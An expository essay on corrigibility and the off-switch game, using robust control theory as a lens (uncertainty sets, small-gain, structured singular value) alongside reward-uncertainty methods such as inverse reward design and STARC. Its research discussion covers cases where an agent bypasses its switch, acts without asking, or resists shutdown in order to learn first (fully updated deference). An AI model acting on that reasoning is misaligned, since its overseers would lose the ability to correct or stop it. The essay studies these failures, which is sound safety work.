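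The *off-switch game* reduces this to a single decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the agent a plan that is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$ and the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch. It can propose the plan and wait, or it can switch itself off. Both players receive these payoffs:

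| Agent's choice | Person presses the switch | Person lets the plan proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the switch exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. Acting is worth the average of $U$, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both whenever the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. In Russell's *Human Compatible*, an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the user refuses in the 40% of cases where the value is negative.

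The result depends on a link between $U$ and whether the button is pressed. If the button were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

People make mistakes, so suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 and switching off 0. Let the person make the wrong call at rate $e$, whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth

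$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e ,$$

which is more than 2 if $e < 0.4$. If the agent instead gives the good outcome probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting $9.5 - 10e$, so the limit falls to 0.05. In general, an agent that gives the plan a probability $p$ of at least one half of being good should wait only if $e < 1 - p$. The person must be less likely to err than the agent thinks it is itself.

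| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a flawless person | Highest error rate at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar balance when the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $h(U)$ be the probability that the person lets a plan of value $U$ proceed, with slope $h'(U)$. The advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is

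$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[h'(U)] - |m| \Pr(\text{correction}),$$

where a correction means that the person overrides the agent's best guess. The average slope measures how strongly approval responds to the quality of the plan, and $\sigma^2$ multiplies it because a more uncertain agent has more to learn. The subtracted part is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that five statistics determine the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

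A designer might try to make an agent defer more by making it doubt more than the evidence warrants, but the agent can then wait when acting would be better. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time and the plan really has a 95% chance of being good. An agent that puts the chance at 60% waits and gets 7.5 on average, where acting would have brought 9. Too little doubt also lowers the payoff. An agent that puts the chance at 95% when it is really 60% acts and gets 2 on average, where waiting would have brought 4. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from excess doubt grew with the number of actions the agent could choose between.

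### The argument for accepting correction

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists what designers want from a switch. People can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks the switch nor forces its use, and it pursues its task effectively the rest of the time. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The case for getting this from uncertainty about the objective rests on five premises:

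1. The agent aims at what the person wants, and gives some probability to its plan being harmful.
2. Its possible objectives include the true one, and its account of how the person chooses is accurate.
3. The person is less likely to misjudge the plan than the agent is.
4. The person knows everything relevant that the agent knows.
5. The person's decision costs nothing to obtain, and the agent has no better way to get the same information.

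Given all of these conditions, the agent calculates that waiting is its best choice, so it needs no special rule about switches. An agent that is certain of $U$ is indifferent to waiting for a flawless person and prefers not to wait for anyone else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that an agent must be uncertain about the person's utility to leave its switch alone. Their agent learns from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter someone prefers in a risotto, and the person gains nothing by lying about preferences.

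### Wrong hypotheses

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges the premise that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is really worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

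The faulty agent has the right probabilities for $\theta$, but it takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because that action looks better to it under both values of $\theta$. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers their average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average however well they play. Adding an off switch worth 0 changes nothing, because 0 is also less than 2 and 54.

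The theorems on deference don't cover this agent, because they assume that it ends up with correct probabilities after seeing the evidence. More evidence about $\theta$ can't correct the sign error, which is present under both hypotheses. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with a similar problem, which plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

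Carey then tries several repairs. Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown order raises the person's average to 0.9, but only if the agent cannot avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy agents shut down too. Giving the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing removes its reason to resist at the button, but it will still avoid the button if it gains even slightly by doing so. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

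Russell's rule of giving no hypothesis zero probability would cover the sign error in principle. Carey, like Shah, doubts that this is computationally feasible, and adds that each approximation in a real system creates another chance for a mistake. Adam Gleave, who worked with Rachel Freedman on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accepts that misspecification is a real problem but points out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. That is fair, but a shutdown mechanism is mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it should depend on as few other parts as possible.

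Less dramatic errors matter too. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who scores actions on ten features, and gave the agent too few or too many features. With extra, irrelevant features, the agent was more obedient than it should have been but eventually reached the best possible performance. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than an agent that follows every order. Hadfield-Menell (2021) adds in his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that an agent with this kind of incomplete model keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

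An agent can sometimes detect that features are missing. In one experiment by Milli and colleagues, the agent obeyed ten orders and checked how often an estimate based on a single order agreed with that order. With the right features the two should nearly always agree, so the agent kept obeying if they often disagreed. This recovered much of the loss, but the check would miss a case Carey describes, in which the agent cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. That agent predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check and then does the wrong thing at every step.

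### People who make mistakes

A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deference ought to depend on how reliable the person is. Milli and colleagues prove that when a person gives repeated orders, the best agent obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the agent can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the right ones.

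Whether this counts against the approach depends on what the switch is for. An agent that ignores the toddler is working properly if the aim is to serve the person well. But if the switch is a last resort against a faulty agent, the faulty agent gets to decide whether to ignore the person using it. Milli and colleagues want agents to judge for themselves when to obey in the long run, but to err towards obedience until their models of people are better.

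The effect of human error is less predictable when agents interact. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies games in which two agents each choose between acting and asking for supervision. In one set of games, where the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, an agent asked *more* often under some conditions as the person supervising became less rational.

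### Private information

An agent can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its objective. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

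| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base the decision only on the version. A user with version 1.0 refuses, since running the code would have an average payoff of −1, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff of the game is then 1. The two do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The user still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, which is higher than any other pair of policies achieves.

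The obvious remedies can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the game's value is 1. If the user sees the full number, the assistant asks only half the time, and the value rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less. Always asking is optimal if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, but this is hardest to arrange for the most worrying systems, which may have far more information than a person could absorb.

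The assistant in these examples isn't malfunctioning, and the user is better off when it acts alone. But an observer would find it hard to tell this assistant from one that bypasses people because its objective is wrong.

### Repeated questions and other sources of evidence

Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the original result also needs the game to end after one round. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the agent has two actions, worth −1 and +1 to the person. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose the other. This is easy to fix by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that the agent can tell which they mean. Questions also take up people's time. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan gains only 0.1 by consulting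 even a flawless person, so it will not ask if the person's time is worth more than that. Freedman and Gleave regard some of this behaviour as acceptable, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

A deeper objection is that an agent with another way to find out what people want might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this as a limit of their model. For the plan with a 60% chance of being good and a person who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. If the agent could disable the switch, study people closely and reach a verdict that is wrong only 2% of the time, that course would be worth 5.8, minus any value lost to the study. If that loss is less than 0.8, the agent does better by not deferring, even though it is uncertain throughout.

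Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI with three possible utility functions. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers move to shut it down and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If those two call for very different outcomes, no compromise between them is good, and the AI does better to shut down and let people pursue the correct one, even if they would do so less well than the AI. But the AI can also avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can and then act on what it has learned. An AI that expects to do this later has a reason to resist shutdown now.

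It doesn't help to make the AI believe that it can never learn which function is right. The AI has a reason to defer only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on the true function, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If the remaining uncertainty really cannot be resolved, the two-line proof applies and the AI pursues one fixed average. According to Arbital, the AI would also resist changes to the rule by which it learns, just as an agent with a fixed objective resists changes to that objective.

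One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correction, so its resistance does no harm. Gleave suggests that this might be acceptable if the agent had learned a person's preferences perfectly, but an agent convinced that you love vanilla ice cream could treat your request for chocolate as a bias to correct for. The Arbital article itself grants that a starting point that was certain to lead to the right objective would remove most of the problem. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's, because uncertainty encourages deference while the agent is learning but doesn't protect anyone if the agent is learning the wrong objective.

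A defender can also say that the agent may take years to learn its objective fully, and that its useful deference until then is worth having. This argument is reasonable for an agent that has no easy way to learn except by asking, but weaker for one that can predict what it will learn and act on that prediction.

### Paying for deference directly

Designers must make the possible objectives, the prior, the model of human error and the agent's method of identifying the person it serves all accurate enough, because a fault in any one of them can remove the agent's incentive to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly finds that deference depends on calibrated uncertainty, on people whose interventions are informative and on the agent having no other source of the same information.

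Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to reward deference itself. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms. They reward waiting for the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in decreasing order. The agent scores +1 on the first term if it waits and −1 if it bypasses the person or shuts itself down. If task payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the weight on waiting must satisfy

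$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 .$$

For example, with $B = 10$, $\alpha_3 = 0.4$, $\alpha_4 = 0.3$ and $\alpha_5 = 0.01$, $\alpha_1$ must exceed 0.65. When it does, no gain elsewhere can make up for bypassing the person, so the agent waits no matter how sure it is that its plan is good, how unreliable the person is, or who holds the private information. In the file-deletion game, it would always ask and would give up the extra 0.75.

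Nayebi also allows for errors in a learned version of these terms. If the learned utility is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and planning falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the probability of a safety violation in one step is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$. $C$ grows as the gaps between the weights shrink. With $\alpha_1 = 0.7$ in the example, $C$ is more than 10, so an error of 0.01 in the learned utility puts the bound above 40%. A larger $\alpha_1$ tightens this part of the bound.

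This is closer to a robust-control guarantee than the off-switch theorem is, because it states how much error the design tolerates. But the error limit has to hold in every situation that could arise, which is hard to check for a learned function, and Nayebi presents data coverage and generalisation as the main remaining problem. Obedience also doesn't ensure good results unless people press the switch whenever stopping is better in expectation, which Nayebi assumes. Good results therefore still depend on a reliable person, although obedience no longer does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and studies when an agent should call on a person whose time is limited.

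### How far the comparison with LQG goes

Doyle's counterexample showed that optimal estimation followed by optimal control is not guaranteed to tolerate errors in the model behind the estimate. Carey's example of a sign error shows that assistance games have no such guarantee either.

In the game studied by Milli and colleagues, the best agent weighs its prior against the person's orders according to how rational it assumes the person to be, much as a Kalman filter balances prediction against measurement. A wrong assumption can therefore change its actions. They also tested a cruder agent that ignores the prior and uses whichever parameters make the orders most probable. Under the standard model of a noisily rational person, a wrong assumption about the amount of noise multiplies all this agent's estimates by the same factor, which doesn't change the action it picks. Like Doyle's repair,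 which made the filter less optimal and the loop more tolerant, ignoring the prior gives up some optimality and makes the agent immune to this error, though not to missing features.

The two cases differ in how much harm a small error can do. In Doyle's plant, a gain error of just over 1% makes the cost infinite, because the error goes round the loop and grows. The off-switch game has no loop. Suppose the agent with the 60% plan thinks that the person errs 41% of the time when the true rate is 39%. It wrongly acts instead of waiting, and gets 2 instead of 2.1. Near the point where its decision flips, the two options are worth almost the same, so a slight error loses little and only a large error, such as a flipped sign, causes a large loss. Mistakes can do more harm when the interaction is repeated. Hadfield-Menell studied an agent helping a person who is still discovering which of several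 options is best. If the person uses actions purely as a code for what they have learned, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes those actions differently from how the person intended.

Engineers can also measure a loop's margin on the real plant by raising the gain and watching how the loop responds. The corresponding margin for deference is the gap between the person's error rate and $1 - p$, the agent's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. Outsiders can estimate the error rate by testing people on cases with known answers. But $p$ comes from the agent's model of what people want, so an agent with a badly wrong model also miscalculates how much reason it has to defer.

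## Describing the uncertainty: sets of models and sets of objectives

Before designing a controller that tolerates errors, an engineer has to say how large the errors can be. Engineers usually do this by combining the nominal model with an unknown part of bounded size. The resulting *uncertainty set* contains every plant the design must work on. A designer can build sets of reward functions in much the same way, but has less evidence for where to set the bound.

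### A nominal plant and an unknown block

Models tend to describe slow movements well and fast ones badly. Let $P_0(j\omega)$ be the nominal plant's response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, written as a complex number in the same way as the loop transfer function. Engineers commonly write the real plant $P$ in one of two ways:

$$P = P_0 + W\Delta \quad \text{(additive)}, \qquad P = P_0\,(1 + W\Delta) \quad \text{(multiplicative)}.$$

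The *perturbation block* $\Delta$ is unknown and can be any stable system that never amplifies a sine wave, so $|\Delta(j\omega)| \le 1$ at every frequency. The weight $W$ is known, and its size at each frequency limits the model's error there. In the multiplicative form, a weight of 0.1 means an error of up to 10%.

*Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows how to find the weight for an uncertain delay. If the plant may respond up to 0.1 seconds late, the relative error is at most about 10% at 1 radian per second. It can reach 200% from about 31 radians per second, because the delay can then be long enough to invert the wave.

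The cruise control from earlier fits the same form. A correction moves the 1,000 kg car three times as strongly as the 3,000 kg car, so we can let the strength $b$ lie between 1 and 3. The middle value is 2, so $b = 2(1 + 0.5\,\delta)$, with a weight of 0.5 and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, covers every mass in the range.

Replacing the number $\delta$ with a block $\Delta$ enlarges the set, because $\Delta$ can have dynamics of any complexity. The set then also includes cars whose throttles lag in ways nobody modelled. This can make a design needlessly cautious, since it must also work on plants that could not exist. An additive set still excludes plants whose unstable modes differ from those of the nominal model, so the designer must get those modes right.

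### The small-gain theorem

To test a design against the whole set, engineers redraw the loop as two parts. One is $\Delta$, and the other, $M$, is everything else, including the nominal plant, the controller and the weight. A signal leaves $\Delta$, passes through $M$ and returns to $\Delta$. The *small-gain theorem* says that if $M$ is stable, the loop is stable for every allowed $\Delta$ exactly when

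$$|M(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

If the condition holds, a signal shrinks on every trip round the loop. Otherwise, some allowed $\Delta$ returns the signal at full strength, timed so that it sustains itself. Lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH) prove both directions.

For the cruise control, let $v_t$ be the output of $\Delta$ when its input is the speed error $e_t$. Leaving out disturbances, the error obeys

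$$e_{t+1} = (1 - 2k)\,e_t - k\,v_t .$$

With $k = 0.5$ the first term vanishes and $e_{t+1} = -0.5\,v_t$. Since $\Delta$ cannot enlarge a signal, each trip around the loop at least halves it, and the loop is stable for every car in the set. For $k$ between 0.5 and 1, the largest value of $|M|$ is $k/(2-2k)$, which is below 1 only if $k < 2/3$. A direct check gives the same limit, because at $k = 2/3$ the lightest car has $bk = 2$, the edge of stability. At $k = 0.75$ the lightest car's errors would grow by a quarter at each step.

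Dahleh and colleagues also use the theorem to show how much speed a controller can lose by being robust. A motor turns a flexible beam, and the nominal model treats the beam as rigid. On this model, their first controller moves the tip to a new position in a fraction of a second. But the model omits the beam's bending motion, which makes it wrong by a factor of up to about 15 near the beam's resonance. With a multiplicative error of size $\ell(\omega)$, the theorem requires $|T(j\omega)|\,\ell(\omega) < 1$, where $T$ is the nominal closed-loop response. The first controller violates this condition from about 3 to 70 radians per second, so the set contains beams on which it is unstable. A second controller satisfies the condition, and its nominal response has the same shape as the first one's but is 1,000 times slower.

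### Using what is known about the errors

Errors often enter a system at separate places, such as an actuator and a sensor. Representing them with a single large $\Delta$ would also allow combinations that cannot happen, such as an actuator error that feeds directly into the sensor reading. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* warns that the small-gain theorem can be very conservative because it ignores this structure.

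Doyle's remedy, from *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982), was to search only over errors with the right structure. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define the *structured singular value* of a matrix $M$ as

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\,\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the given structure},\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\,\}} .$$

Here $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch a vector, and the determinant is zero when a signal can go round the loop and come back unchanged. So the minimum is the size of the smallest error that destabilises the loop, and $\mu$ is its reciprocal. If no such error exists, $\mu$ is zero. The loop is stable for all structured errors of size up to 1 exactly when $\mu(M(j\omega)) < 1$ at every frequency.

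Suppose there are two separate errors, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. A signal is multiplied by 4 on its way from the first to the second, and by 0.01 on its way back. A signal that passes through both errors and returns to its starting point is therefore multiplied by $0.04\,\delta_1\delta_2$. This factor can reach 1 only if at least one error is as large as 5, so $\mu = 0.2$. An unstructured block could send the amplified signal directly back to where it came from, so an error of 0.25 would be enough to make the factor 1. Knowing that the errors are separate therefore raises the guaranteed tolerance from 0.25 to 5, a factor of 20.

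In this example, an engineer could get the right answer by changing the units of the two signals until both paths had a strength of 0.2. Software applies the same rescaling to larger problems to get an upper bound on $\mu$. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese state in *Robust Performance and Introduction to the Structured Singular Value Function* that this bound is exact for up to three separate blocks but not in general. Computing $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard, as ONERA's *smart bench* notes, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds.

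### Getting the set from data

The theorems take the weight $W$ as given, but choosing it requires knowledge of the plant. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, observed that a model is a good approximation only for inputs of limited size and frequency, and complained that modellers rarely state those limits.

*Coarse identification* estimates the limits from data. In *Coarse-ID Control*, Recht describes how an engineer fits a rough model to measurements, estimates how far it may be from the truth, and then designs one controller that works for every model within that distance. The engineer can get the distance from a theorem or estimate it with the *bootstrap*, by repeating the fit on simulated data sets and measuring how much the result varies.

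Recht's example is an invented data centre with three racks of computers. Without cooling, each rack's temperature error grows by 1% per step, and each rack also warms its neighbours slightly. The objective gives cooling a weight of 1,000 and temperature a weight of 1. If noise pushes a rack's estimated growth factor just below 1, the model wrongly implies that the rack cools by itself. A certainty-equivalent controller then saves electricity by hardly cooling it, and the rack overheats. In simulations, such controllers often failed to stabilise the true system, while the robust design was reliable. The robust design performed only slightly worse with a bootstrap estimate of the model error than with the true model error. Recht adds that acting on the best estimate seems to work quite well in industry, and that nobody yet has a good account of when it is safe.

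### A ball around a reward function

The simplest set of objectives is a ball. The designer writes a nominal reward $r_0$ and assumes that the true reward differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Summing the possible error over time gives, for every policy,

$$|J(\pi; P, r) - J(\pi; P, r_0)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} .$$

The return of the policy that is best for $r_0$ is therefore at most twice this amount below the best possible return under the true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

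A ball of this kind does not change a worst-case planner's choice of policy, however. The worst reward in the ball is the nominal one lowered by $\varepsilon$ everywhere, which lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the planner picks the policy it would have picked with no uncertainty. It becomes cautious only if some rewards are more uncertain than others. Structure is therefore needed here to make the planner cautious, whereas in control it removes needless caution.

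The assumption is also hard to check. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that testing a learned reward on a data set shows its accuracy only for similar data. A policy that optimises the reward moves to different states, where the error may be larger. Lehtomaki made the same complaint, but an engineer can usually drive the plant into the new range and measure it.

### The rewards that fit a person's answers

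An agent can narrow the set of possible rewards by asking the person questions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) start with upper and lower limits on the reward for each state and action, and ask yes-or-no questions of the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?" Each answer raises a lower limit or reduces an upper one. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, which standard optimisation software can handle. Observed behaviour can also add constraints, if we assume the person acts optimally.

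People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so we can ask them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble instead. Let the best outcome be worth 1 and the worst 0. The gamble gives the best outcome with probability $b$ and the worst otherwise. Someone who prefers the certain outcome values it at $b$ or more. Five such answers can narrow the range of possible values from a width of 1 to about 0.03. Fixing the values of the best and worst outcomes also puts reward functions on a common scale, so that we can compare them.

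Regan and Boutilier choose questions by how much an answer could reduce the largest possible loss, without trying to determine the whole reward function. If the known limits already show that a region is not worth entering, its exact value doesn't matter. The method has two weaknesses. People may confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good states, and Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their questions don't address this. Each answer also permanently removes part of the set of possible rewards, so a single mistaken answer can remove the true one.

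### Treating a written reward as evidence

A probability distribution avoids such hard cuts. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer one from the reward function that a designer has written. They assume that the designer tested this proxy reward in certain environments and chose it because it produced good behaviour *there*. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy's weights on a list of features, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. Then

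$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for $w^*$:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*) .$$

The divisor $Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the inference would favour weights that give all behaviour a high reward.

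If a robot's training map has no lava, the robot behaves the same whatever weight the proxy gives to lava, so the proxy contains no evidence about the true weight. The robot's beliefs about lava stay as wide as they were before it saw the proxy, while its beliefs about grass and dirt become narrower. A ball can't represent this uneven uncertainty because it has the same width in every direction.

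Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot must reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained lava (66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava). They compared how often the robot entered lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used the inferred distribution. To use the distribution, the planner sampled possible weights from it and scored each step with whichever sampled weights gave that step the lowest reward.

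In the easier conditions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain. One of these conditions gave it two sensors that agreed during training. In testing, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, which imitates a loophole in a reward. In the harder conditions, the robot had only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and no lava indicator. The proxy was meant to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The simulated designer either fitted it to 1,000 examples of these three terrains or built a classifier for them and attached the rewards to its output.

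The robot that used the inferred distribution entered lava less often, both with indicators and with raw observations. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, partly because it could label a lava cell as the target before any reward was calculated.

The result depends on the cautious planner as well as on the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a planner that averaged over the distribution would ignore the uncertainty, as the two-line proof about average rewards implies. They also found that the worst-case choice changes if every feature shifts by a constant, so they needed a reference point. Comparing each option with the average features from training worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. The robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. The experiment used simulated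 designers whose errors followed the formula the robot assumed, so it doesn't show how well the formula describes real designers.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same inference to choose which environment to show the designer next. The system keeps a distribution over possible true rewards, proposes the environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, and asks the designer for a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives tested. Choosing environments this way resembles choosing an experiment that reveals a plant's most important parameters. He and Dragan say that the method works best if the environments available during development include everything the car will meet after release.

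### Why behaviour leaves many rewards possible

More data shrinks the set of plausible plants towards the true one, provided the experiments excite the whole system. For rewards, some ambiguity remains however much data there is. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and Abate that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other using only three kinds of change.

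- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.
- Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

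Knowing how a person ranks every possible policy would not determine the reward any more exactly than this. The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's delivery reaches the north door or the south door with equal probability. A reward of 1 for north and 0 for south then has the same average as the reverse. If a new corridor lets the robot choose the door, it should choose north under the first reward and south under the second. Potential shaping is safer because it leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

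Behaviour reveals much less than a full ranking, because it shows only what the person chose. In an early paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Methods for inferring rewards need further assumptions to exclude such answers.

The ambiguity grows when nobody knows how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure by which the person turns a reward into actions. The same behaviour could come from a planner that always picks the worse option under the opposite reward, or from one that ignores rewards and follows fixed habits. They proved that degenerate pairs like these are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, so choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out.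 Some assumption about how people err has to come from outside the behavioural data. Inverse reward design also makes such an assumption, since its $\beta$ and its formula describe the designer's mistakes.

Inference can still be useful, because asking the person directly, or testing them on problems with known goals, gives evidence about the planner as well as the reward. But an error in the model of the person can rule out the true reward without leaving any sign in the data.

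### A feature that nobody listed

A perturbation block can cover dynamics that no one thought of. The designer of the beam's controller needed only a limit on how much all the bending motions together could change the response, not a model of each one. Sets of reward functions rarely work this way, because they usually consist of different weights on a fixed list of features. If the true reward depends on noise and noise is not on the list, every reward in the set is wrong because it leaves noise out, however widely the weights vary.

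A ball in which the reward of each state can vary separately does include such rewards, if the description of the state distinguishes quiet from loud. In the harder Lavaland conditions, for example, lava still differed from the other terrains in the raw observations, so some of the possible rewards penalised lava even though no one had named it. The classifier discarded much of that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the observations were just the colours of the terrain, with rewards still linear in them, the set of possible rewards would probably contain no good approximation to the true reward.

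However, a richer description enlarges the set, which weakens the guarantees. In control, physical knowledge such as a measured resonance or a maximum delay justifies the limit on the uncertainty block. It is hard to say what would justify a limit on how much people might care about something nobody has listed.

### Close numbers and opposite behaviour

The numerical size of a reward error can be a misleading measure of its effect on behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward $R$ and any positive multiple of it make the same behaviour optimal, though the two can be arbitrarily far apart numerically. For a small positive $\varepsilon$, the rewards $\varepsilon R$ and $-\varepsilon R$ are numerically close, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

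Engineers avoid a similar trap with the multiplicative form, which measures error relative to the nominal plant. If the weight is below 1, no change in gain within the set can reverse the direction of the plant's response. The STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics do something comparable for rewards. The calculation first replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between outcomes. It then divides each representative by its size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

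For a single state with three actions, one version of the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. The table uses Euclidean distance before and after standardising.

| Rewards for the three actions | Compared with | Plain distance | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 300, 200, 100 | 370 | 0 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 | 0.07 | 2 (the maximum) |

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on *worst-case regret*, roughly the most someone could lose under one reward by optimising the other. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means a large loss is possible. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

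A bound on the STARC distance from the nominal reward is a proper counterpart to a relative error bound on a plant, and the set of all rewards within that bound would have a clear meaning. However, the distance depends on the environment's transitions, so a bound that holds during training may not hold after deployment. Computing the distance to the true reward also requires knowing the true reward. Researchers know it in test problems where they chose the reward themselves, but for real preferences they would need to bound the distance indirectly, again using a model of the person.

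### Should alignment adopt formal control theory?

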